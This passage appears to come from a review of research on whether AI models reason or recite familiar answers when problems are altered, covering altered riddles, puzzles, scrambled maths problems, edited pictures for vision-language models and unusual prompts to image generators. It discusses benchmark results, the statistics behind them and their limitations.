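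Other researchers changed the rules of familiar tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues asked models, for example, to add numbers in base nine, where 5 + 7 is written 13. The models had some success on the altered tasks but consistently did worse than under the usual rules.

Two benchmarks from 2024 build on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. GSM1k consists of new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families did noticeably worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. GSM-Symbolic turns GSM8K problems into templates with exchangeable names and numbers. Accuracy fell when the numbers changed, and fell much further when the problem included a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't.

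In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) raise a fair objection to changing the numbers in a problem. A model that then fails may have failed to follow the reasoning or simply miscalculated. They also note that the best models now score close to full marks on GSM8K, so such rewrites can do little to distinguish between leading models.

### Riddles without the trick

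Riddles avoid a problem with arithmetic puzzles, because the altered version of a riddle is usually easier than the original. Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left. In another riddle, the question is what to call a fly without wings, and the answer is a walk. The altered version changes "without wings" to "with wings", so the answer is a fly.

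Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 items ten times, giving one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Another language model graded the 5,400 responses, and a person who independently graded 240 of them agreed closely with its grades. The main scoring accepted any logically valid answer. For example, if a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, a model could still say that his horse was called Sunday, as long as it also said that he left on the day Monday.

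The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered versions.

A hundred adults showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Each answered three riddles of each kind, on paper and without a time limit. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so knowledge of the originals is one obvious reason why the models did so much better than people on them. The people's results on the altered riddles are more informative, because confusing wording should have misled people too. But people looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

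Looking for a trick accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, or about 45% of all their responses to these riddles. This figure differs slightly from the bias rate because it can include answers in which a model invents a new trick instead of repeating the original answer. Such answers show that the model treated the problem as a riddle, but not that it remembered this particular one.

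One could argue that the models were being reasonable, because text that sounds like a riddle nearly always contains a trick, and many of the altered versions still end with "How is that possible?", which hints at something puzzling. Fascendini and colleagues respond to the first point that, whatever one calls the behaviour, the models didn't check whether the content required a trick. Their response is convincing for most of these items, because it is easy to check that six eggs minus five leaves one.

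### How much of this is recall?

Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and had it complete the rest. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the true ending. In a pilot test, 20% of a riddle was often too little to identify it, while 60% left mostly the stock question at the end, which a model could guess without knowing the riddle.

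They then found that each increase of one standard deviation in recall score was associated with 1.43 times the odds of answering the original correctly and 0.76 times the odds of answering the altered version correctly. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For a model with a 50% chance of answering each version correctly, the same increase in recall would go with a chance of about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

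These effects are moderate, and the comparison between models is more informative. In the table, a riddle counts as recited if the score was at least 0.8.

| Model | Riddles recited | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 |
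| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 |

The three models that recited the fewest riddles did better on the altered versions than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, beat the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 by 23 points. One would expect this if knowing a riddle made it harder to notice a change to it.

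Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same number of riddles and answered the originals about equally well, but on the altered versions Gemini lost 10 points and Claude lost 63. Gemini had evidently memorised the originals and still responded to the altered wording, so memorising a riddle doesn't force a model to repeat its original answer.

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning for these answers. They explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5, whose requests kept timing out, and left the other models at their default settings. If a provider's default included some hidden reasoning, that might explain part of the difference between models.

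### Puzzles with reasoning switched on

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability problems, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% accuracy on 50 ordinary exercises from a university textbook and 59% on 20 problems where intuition tends to mislead people. The best result on the counterintuitive problems was 84%, from GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning made a modest difference on the textbook exercises and a much larger one on the counterintuitive problems.

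Avena and colleagues also wrote disguised versions of famous paradoxes, keeping the mathematical structure but changing the story. With one exception, the models solved the famous versions almost perfectly. Performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions, and the worst results came from models that answered without reasoning. Some of the success on the famous versions must therefore have depended on their familiar wording.

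The size of this effect is uncertain. A new story can make a problem harder to follow, which would exaggerate the role of recall. But some of the stronger models' answers named the original paradox despite the new story, so their scores on the rewritten version may still have benefited from recall. With only 20 counterintuitive problems in the collection, a few unusually hard rewrites could also change the average considerably.

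One problem is closer to an altered riddle, because its correct answer is the opposite of the famous version's. In the famous version, the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times out of three.

In Avena and colleagues' version, the doors hide a car and two sheep. The contestant wants one particular sheep, the "golden" one, because a billionaire will pay a great deal to get it back. The host doesn't know that this sheep is special. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both of the others do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

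At the start, each of the three prizes is behind the contestant's door with probability 1/3. If the golden sheep is there, the host can only reveal the ordinary sheep. If the ordinary sheep is there, he can only reveal the golden one, which didn't happen. If the car is there, he reveals the ordinary sheep half the time. The probability that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore

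$$P(\text{golden sheep behind chosen door})=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot 1}{\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac23$$

So the contestant should stay. Several models still gave the famous answer, which is to switch. The calculation is short and these models could do much harder mathematics, so the most likely explanation is that the familiar set-up of doors, host and offer to switch prompted the familiar answer. But this is only one problem, and many people would get it wrong for the same reason.

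The results fit what McCoy and colleagues found with o1-preview. Reasoning helps most where a quick answer would be wrong, but it doesn't remove the bias towards familiar answers.

### Scrambled and renamed problems

Other tests change how a problem looks but not its answer. Golikov and colleagues scrambled competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the word order, wrote the text in a zigzag across several rows, or mixed two problems together letter by letter. They told the models how to undo each change, except for one that only inserted the words "not not" and needed no decoding. All eight models could reason before answering.

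Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and as much as 54% for open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

Rearranging a problem's text mostly tests whether a model can read it. The mathematics stays the same whether the text is written in rows that alternate between left to right and right to left, or in columns that alternate between down and up. Yet on the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the rows and 65% with the columns, while Qwen3, an open model, scored 16% and about 1%. Neither recall nor mathematical skill could explain such a difference between two layouts of the same text. The output limit may have lowered scores further, because an answer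 counted as wrong if the model ran out of tokens while still decoding the layout.

The benchmark can't rule out recall either. A model that unscrambles a published problem recovers the original wording, and a memorised answer would still be correct. Golikov and colleagues say that changing the numbers is the way to test for memorisation. Their result shows that the best models can now solve problems that aren't presented in their usual form, which is a large advance on GPT-4's attempts at simple ciphers. But the decoded text was ordinary English and mathematics, the kind of likely output that McCoy and colleagues had found easiest for models to produce.

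*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined changes of wording with a direct check for recall. It studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In each of 88 challenges, a model had to analyse a program with the usual professional tools and recover a secret string called a flag. The challenges came from two public collections, the easier picoCTF and the harder NYU-CTF, and people have published solutions to many such challenges online.

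To test recall, the researchers gave models the description of each challenge without the program and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, so it had almost certainly seen them before. No model reproduced an NYU-CTF flag exactly, and at most 3.3% of the answers shared at least four characters in a row with the true flag.

The researchers then renamed challenges that a model had already solved, or paraphrased their descriptions, and had the model try again. On picoCTF, the models solved at least 95% of these challenges again. On NYU-CTF, Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 92% again, but GPT-5 solved only 70% after renaming and 75% after paraphrasing.

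Oddly, the larger losses came from the collection where the models had recalled almost nothing. Chance may explain much of this. The models attempted each challenge once, and the researchers repeated only the ones they solved. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each challenge, whatever their names. If it repeats only the challenges it solved the first time, it will solve about 70% of those, an apparent loss of 30 points without any memorisation. On easy challenges, where success is nearly certain, the loss would be close to zero. Repeating the solved challenges unchanged would show how much of the loss is due to the new wording.

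These results therefore probably understate how well the models' skill survives a change of name. However, the program and its flag stayed the same. A model that recognised the program could have recalled a published solution despite the new name, which would have inflated the results.

The record of how the models worked gives better evidence that they analysed the programs, at least on NYU-CTF, the harder collection. There, 76% of successful attempts identified the program's central algorithm, compared with 46% of failed ones. On picoCTF, 77% of successful attempts and 95% of failed ones did so, which means that models often found the flag without a full analysis. Shortcuts in easy challenges could explain this as well as recall could.

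### Tracing answers back to the training data

Researchers with access to a model's training data can investigate more directly where its answers come from. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) counted how often a phrase from a question and a related phrase from its answer occurred in the same training document. They checked whether the model gave more probability to answers whose phrases occurred more often with those in the question, and they call a strong correlation distributional memorisation. The term is broad. It refers to how closely a model follows the frequencies in its data and doesn't require the model to have stored any particular document.

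For trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 and rose with model size. It was weaker on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, where it was stronger for questions that relied mainly on knowledge than for those that required reasoning. There was no significant correlation for translation or for the mathematics problems in GSM8K. When translating, larger models also produced more combinations of phrases that did not appear in their training data.

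Recall predictably matters most for facts, since nobody can work out a country's capital from general principles. But the result for mathematics is weak evidence of reasoning, because the study's main models, the Pythia family with up to 12 billion parameters, solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. We can't learn much from them about how capable models solve these problems.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing kinds of problem that their models got right at least 80% of the time. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line. They then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had affected each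 answer.

The counterfactual measure of memorisation would require far too much retraining for 5 million documents, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,\theta^*)$$

θ* stands for the model's trained parameters, x for a training document and f for the loss on the model's answer. The last term describes how changing the parameters would change the loss on the document. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the current parameters. Its inverse converts the last term into an estimate of how the parameters would move if the document had slightly more weight in training. The first term converts this movement into a change in the loss on the answer.

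The answers to factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answers to mathematical questions almost never did, even when they occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for mathematical questions often demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or computer code for calculating a slope. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. Each document usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, so the models were drawing on many documents at once.

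This is good evidence that the models had learned methods and weren't looking up answers to these problems. The evidence is limited because the problems were simple, the documents were a small sample of the training data, and the method transferred only between problems of the same type. Ruis and colleagues conclude that training data may not need to cover every case if it demonstrates procedures well. That would be a better reason to use large datasets than the hope that they cover everything.

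But a model can also apply a learned procedure in the wrong place. Looking for a hidden trick is one such procedure, and thousands of riddles on the web demonstrate it. Most of the errors on altered riddles involved looking for a trick, so some may have come from this general procedure and others from a stored answer to the particular riddle. Influence estimates could help distinguish the two. If a model answers that the last person took the basket, and the most influential documents are copies of the egg riddle, it is probably repeating a stored answer. If they are riddles of all kinds, it has learned how riddles usually work and wrongly treated this question as one.

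## Altered pictures shown to models that answer questions about images

Unlike the text of a riddle, a picture is converted before it reaches a language model, and the conversion can lose details such as an extra leg. When a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, the part that produces the answer may never have received information about the fifth leg.

### From picture to answer

In a typical model of this kind, a vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A further step converts these lists into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model uses them and the question to write an answer. Developers often train the language model on text alone before connecting it to the vision encoder. Because text repeatedly mentions four-legged dogs, the model could answer that a dog has four legs without any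 picture.

Vo and colleagues tested where LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, loses the information about an animal's fifth leg. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model at each of three points to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. If a classifier succeeds, the numbers at that point must contain the information needed to tell them apart. They did the same with drawings of four or five rectangles. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

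| Where the answer comes from | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier on the vision encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier after the translation step | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although its last layer still contained enough information to identify most of them. This suggests that the language model didn't use information that was available to it.

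The classifiers may have had an unfair advantage, however. They trained on about 5,600 pictures for this one distinction, and they may have learned to detect traces of editing, because an image generator had added the fifth leg to an ordinary picture. The rectangle pictures don't have this problem, but the model's own answers about them were right only 65.5% of the time. There is no usual number of rectangles, so part of this small model's trouble was with counting itself.

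### VLMBias

In May 2025, VLMBias reported the first large set of results on commercial models. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. On the main test they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their responses gave the canonical answer.

| Subject | Correct | Canonical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
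| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Invented grids with one odd cell | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |

The illusions raise the models' average accuracy because they came with yes-or-no questions and about half of their pictures were unaltered, so guessing would score 50%. With the illusions excluded, the models were right 11.4% of the time and gave the canonical answer 80.1% of the time.

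On the illusions, accuracy was 78.0% for the originals and 23.7% for the altered versions, in which the textbook answer is wrong. Alzahrani and colleagues cite an earlier paper on the same weakness, Tomer Ullman's *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), which reports that models see illusions where there are none. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception in VLMBias, doing better on the altered illusions (65.9%) than on the originals (42.7%), so it can't simply have been repeating textbook answers.

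Vo and colleagues also showed models an animal's ordinary picture beside its altered version and asked whether the two animals had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" for only 11.8% of the pairs. A model could get this right by spotting the difference without counting, so poor counting is an unlikely explanation for the failure. But a model that judged each picture separately and answered "four" for both would also conclude that the numbers match.

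Removing the background left only the logo from a picture of a car, or little more than the legs of an animal. This raised accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and lowered the bias rate by 40.58 points. Only about half of the canonical answers that disappeared became correct answers, and the rest became different mistakes. The familiar setting evidently prompted the usual answer, but many of the models also counted badly without it.

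An experiment with hints had a similar result. The researchers gave two models labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, and told them that the labels were verified and that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. With o4-mini, the share of answers giving the usual number of legs fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but accuracy reached only 8.3%, so nearly four answers in five were wrong in some other way. A bias towards four legs can't have been o4-mini's only problem. The hint also made it easy to guess one more than the usual number, so GPT-4.1's improvement is less impressive than it seems.

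Milder instructions achieved little. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible added 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check added 2.70.

Some of the models could reason before answering. On the questions used for this analysis, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer and then declined, while the bias rate fell throughout. Vo and colleagues conclude that overthinking does harm. But the models chose how long to reason, and they may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them, which would produce the same decline. The model o3 didn't reason at all on 36.1% of the questions, presumably because they seemed easy.

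People and at least one model could answer correctly for most of the altered animals. In a study with 78 participants, people who saw an altered animal for a fifth of a second were right half the time and gave the canonical answer 34% of the time. After two seconds, they were right 93.8% of the time. Moondream-2B, a very small model, answered correctly for 74.4% of the altered animals. Its developers trained it to mark the position of each object it counts, and adding up those positions makes it less likely to give a remembered total.

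Newer models did better, but unevenly. GPT-5 averaged 30.7% across the seven subjects and counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time, but scored only 4.8% on animals. Grok-4 averaged 17.7%.

### CounterCount

VLMBias used a narrow range of edits, most of which changed a count by one. CounterCount is broader, with 554 pairs covering 379 subjects in 17 categories. Examples include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels, Mount Fuji with four peaks and Hello Kitty with one eye. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 14 open models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

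People did almost equally well on both kinds of picture, but the models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on familiar pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, and 77% of their errors were canonical. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on familiar pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, where two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1%. The models' ranking on familiar pictures therefore did not match their ranking on altered ones.

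The results confirm that small counts are the best way to rule out weak counting. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, but it showed no such decline on familiar pictures. If the models had counted the familiar pictures too, accuracy should have fallen there as well, so they were probably recalling many of those answers.

The bias rate was much higher when an edit removed something from the picture, such as one of a cat's legs (64% to 67%), than when it added something (22% to 36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook and that the models fill the gap from prior knowledge.

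Answering "four" when a picture shows three legs may be a reasonable inference. In ordinary photographs, one leg is often hidden behind another, so a picture that shows three legs usually shows a four-legged cat. The question was how many legs the cat has, not how many are visible. This can't explain the errors on added parts, because no ordinary photograph shows a cat with three tails.

The categories differed just as much. Models gave the canonical answer for 73% of altered bugs but only 9% of altered houses. A cottage with three chimneys is unusual but possible, so the usual number is a weaker guide for houses. Bugs also have more legs than most animals, which makes counting harder, so we can't attribute the whole difference to expectations.

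### Does size help?

In CounterCount, larger models from the same open family were generally more accurate on altered pictures and gave fewer canonical answers. Gemma-3 was the exception, as its larger models did worse. By contrast, Vo and colleagues had found that the bias rate rose from 52.6% to 67.9% between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 59.0% to 72.3% between two sizes of Pixtral. They took this as a sign that models with more knowledge are more biased.

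Their accuracy figures suggest a milder conclusion, because the larger models were about as accurate as the smaller ones. From the smaller model to the larger, accuracy fell from 16.6% to 13.9% for Qwen and rose from 12.2% to 13.6% for Pixtral. The larger models differed mainly in the kind of mistake they made, with far fewer scattered errors and more canonical ones, as one would expect if they knew the usual answers better but counted no better. The comparison includes only two pairs of older models, so CounterCount is the better guide to recent ones. The best model it tested was still far less accurate on altered pictures than on familiar ones.

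### Blurring, warning and reasoning

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to make the models rely less on the usual answer. This table shows the average change on altered pictures, in percentage points, when the models chose from four options.

| Change | Accuracy | Bias rate | Models tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur everything except the parts to count | +4.3 | −4.8 | 16 |
| Warn that some counts may be unrealistic | +4.3 | −4.8 | 16 |
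| Let the model reason before answering | +3.8 | −3.2 | 4 |

Blurring made the subject harder to recognise, so the improvement suggests that recognition triggers some of the canonical answers. The effect was much smaller than the effect of removing backgrounds in VLMBias, partly because models could still recognise the subject from the sharp parts, such as a bird's leg.

Naming the subject in the question seems to matter less than showing it in the picture. When the researchers replaced "parrot" with "animal", accuracy and bias hardly changed. In VLMBias, however, adding names to the questions lowered the accuracy of two models by 4.75 points on average. Most of that loss came from chess pieces and flags. Accuracy on animals was already close to zero, so it had little room to fall. A name may add little once a model has recognised a parrot from the picture, but this doesn't show that the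 model learned about parrots from pictures, since a picture can also trigger something it learned from text.

The warning eliminated only about one canonical answer in eight. Such a small effect is evidence against the idea that "four" is a sensible answer for a model with unreliable vision. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the models miscount, which CounterCount can't measure because it has no neutral objects.

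### The attention experiments

If the evidence reaches the model, perhaps the model gives it too little weight. In a transformer, each token draws on the others through attention, a set of weights that add up to one. If z_j is the score of token j, its weight is

$$A_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A network computes many sets of attention weights in parallel, in units called heads. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention the token that produces the answer gave to the image patches containing the altered parts. In Qwen3-VL-8B, these patches received 35.2% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, and in Gemma-3-4B they received 19.6% more.

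This is only a correlation. Some altered parts may be more conspicuous, which would both attract attention and make them easier to count. The researchers therefore changed the attention directly. They added log α to the scores of the relevant patches, which multiplies e^(z_j) by α before the weights are rescaled. If those patches had 10% of the attention, setting α to 3 would raise their share to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

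Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models, and the bias rate fell by 4.0 points. The models received no new picture, so some of the evidence must already have been available to them. The 3.3-point gain is an upper estimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best one, which favours settings that did well by chance. For Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate open model, the gain was 0.9 points, or five pictures out of 554. The method also requires people to mark the altered parts in advance, and those marks direct the model to them.

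Vo and colleagues mapped the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found a possible reason why so much help achieved less than one might expect. On an Audi logo with five rings, the model attended strongly to all five and still answered "4". This is only one example, but it shows that attention to the right place doesn't guarantee a correct count.

Weakening the misleading evidence may work better than strengthening the correct evidence. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) translated a model's internal representation of each image patch into approximate words. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some patches translate to "peacock" and others to "leg". The researchers blocked the patches that translated to the subject. As a control, they blocked the same number of random patches that translated to neither the subject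 nor the correct answer.

On a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures, blocking the subject improved leg counting by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 17.9 for Gemma-4 31B. It beat the random control on every task. These gains are several times as large as those from amplifying attention, although the two studies used different pictures. They are also better evidence of what causes the errors, because removing the cue to the animal's identity eliminated some of them.

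### Learning from a few examples

The usual answer can also displace the correct one in tasks other than counting. Kesheng Chen and colleagues published CDH-Bench in 2026 to test whether common sense overrides visible evidence. It contains 300 pairs of pictures and covers three types of anomaly, one of which is counting. Alzahrani and colleagues object that some of the pictures in CDH-Bench are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues' pictures include animals in the wrong colour, traffic signs in the wrong shape, and objects in unusual positions.

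They placed up to 32 worked examples in the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. For instance, a model might see pictures of a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, with their leg counts, before a question about the three-legged peacock. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to count legs, but they might be enough to stop a model that can already count them from defaulting to the usual number.

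With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, scores on both kinds of picture should have risen about equally. The smaller models improved less, and the difference between the two kinds of picture was less clear.

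This is strong evidence that some of the failures on altered pictures don't come from missing abilities, but weaker evidence that the models had been ignoring what they should have used. The researchers balanced ordinary and altered pictures among the examples where possible, so the examples also taught the models that altered pictures were common. A model that weighed uncertain evidence sensibly would then rely less on the usual answer, so it would do better on altered pictures and, if its vision was imperfect, slightly worse on ordinary ones. Qwen3-VL 235B showed this pattern in leg counting, gaining 29.4 points on altered pictures and losing 6.3 on ordinary ones.

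Examples showing only ordinary animals would help to separate the two explanations. They would still demonstrate how to count visible legs, but they would give no evidence that odd animals were likely to appear. If accuracy on altered pictures rose just as much with these examples, a change in expectations could not explain the improvement.

The examples helped less with animals that had four or five visible legs than with those that had fewer. When Wang and colleagues used groups of eight to 16 plain shapes, which involve no expectation about animals, the examples didn't reliably help, and they lowered accuracy for some numbers. So a few examples can bring out an ability that a model already has, but they won't give it a new one.

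Labelled examples don't help every model much. In VLMBias, two labelled examples without a hint raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals by 15.8 points but o4-mini's by only 1.7. Some of o4-mini's answers included doubts about whether the labels were correct.

### Which models the results cover

Wang and colleagues tested only open models. Alzahrani and colleagues included two closed ones, but neither was its company's largest, and both answered without reasoning. The 3.8-point gain from reasoning comes from a single run of four open models, two of them small. A large closed model with time to reason could do much better than these averages suggest, or it could still fail. GPT-5 did much better with chess pieces but failed on an extra leg.

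Another limitation is that image generators made all the pictures in CounterCount. People found them clear, but traces of the editing could affect a vision encoder in ways that people don't notice. Real photographs of three-legged dogs would avoid this problem, but they rarely come with an otherwise identical photograph of the same dog with four legs.

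## Unusual requests to image and video generators

Asking an image generator for a five-legged dog tests much the same thing as showing a picture of one to a model that answers questions about images, except that the generator's errors can't come from misreading a picture. If it draws an ordinary dog, it may have handled the prompt badly, it may be unable to draw a set number of legs, or the dogs in its training data may have biased it towards drawing four. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the generator turns a prompt into an image.

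### How a prompt turns noise into a picture

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, describe the usual procedure. During training, a program blends each picture z₀ with random noise ε:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number t rises from 0 to its maximum T, ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0, so z_T is almost pure noise. The network receives the blend, the step number and the picture's caption, and learns to predict the noise. (Stable Diffusion does this with a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end.)

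To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise at step T and works backwards. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the program removes some of it, often over 24 to 50 steps in total. The early steps largely settle the layout and rough shapes, and the later ones add texture. If a person on a horse has begun to appear after ten steps, the remaining steps will mostly refine that layout.

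At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt c and another with an empty prompt, written ∅. The program combines them in what researchers call classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+\omega\left[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the difference the prompt makes. A guidance strength ω above 1 amplifies this difference, so the picture matches the prompt more closely.

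Guidance does not always override a strong association learned in training. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RADIANCE*, consider prompts such as "a thorny dolphin". Thorns and dolphins are both familiar, but they almost never appear together in the training data. During sampling, the usual look of a dolphin can suppress the thorns, an effect they call "prior dominance". *DCR* (2026) describes the same problem with scenes that are possible in reality, such as a snowy beach or a rainbow at night.

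Guidance helps little when a network hardly distinguishes a request from its familiar counterpart, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose pictures of an astronaut riding a horse are 1,000 times as common in the training data as pictures of a horse riding an astronaut, and that, for the network, the prompt "a horse riding an astronaut" fits the rare picture 20 times better than the common one. Guidance of strength 5 raises this ratio to roughly the fifth power, 3.2 million, which easily outweighs 1,000. But the captions for the two pictures contain the same words, and a network barely sensitive to their order might have a ratio of only 2. The fifth power of 2 is 32, so the common picture would still be about 31 times as likely. Real samplers only approximate this rule.

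### Reversed riders, full glasses and clocks

Three well-known test requests are a horse riding an astronaut, a wine glass filled to the brim, and a clock showing a time other than ten past ten. The wine glass is difficult because photographs usually show wine glasses partly full, and the clock is difficult because advertisers like to set watches to ten past ten.

Clocks have an advantage over legs as a probe, because a random mistake is unlikely to look like the canonical answer, 10:10. A 12-hour dial can show 720 times to the minute, so if a generator drew wrong times at random, only about 1.5% would fall within five minutes of 10:10. A generator that often draws 10:10 when asked for half past four is almost certainly falling back on a template. One that draws many different wrong times probably can't place the hands correctly.

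The horse is still used as a test. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) includes it among sample prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model. But success with any of these three requests is now weak evidence of a general ability, because they are so well known that developers have every reason to add suitable pictures to their training data. A generator that can draw a full wine glass may still fail on an equally odd but less famous request.

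Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, used a much larger set of requests. They sorted the mistakes of image generators into 27 categories and wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each. Five open models drew every prompt, and people judged whether each picture avoided the mistake in question. These are some of the success rates (SD stands for Stable Diffusion, and SDXL is an older version of it):

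| Category | Example | Flux | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours | A red sheep driving a white car | 93% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 40% |
| Unexpected background | A person working on a laptop in a jungle | 76% | 69% | 73% | 54% | 54% |
| Positions | A puppy balanced on a dog's head | 50% | 23% | 17% | 23% | 10% |
| Reversed roles | A unicorn riding a man on the moon | 7% | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
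| Numbers | Two red apples and three yellow bananas | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for reversed roles correspond to five correct pictures out of 150. Most of the models did well on odd colours and unexpected backgrounds but had far more difficulty when the prompt reversed who was doing what to whom, so strangeness alone can't explain these failures.

But the models also did poorly with other positions, so some of the failures with unicorns may reflect a general weakness with relations. Testing a matched prompt, "a man riding a unicorn", would show how much the reversal adds to the failures. A count of the failed pictures that showed the man on the unicorn, the equivalent of the bias rate, would also help.

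Given the results in the bottom row, a five-legged dog is a poor test of memorisation for these models. A generator that can't draw two apples and three bananas will probably get a dog's legs wrong whatever it has learned about dogs. In a separate test of counting, Flux succeeded with 66% of prompts for one object, 10% for two and 3% for three. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the leading commercial generators of 2026 can do.

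### Starting from something common

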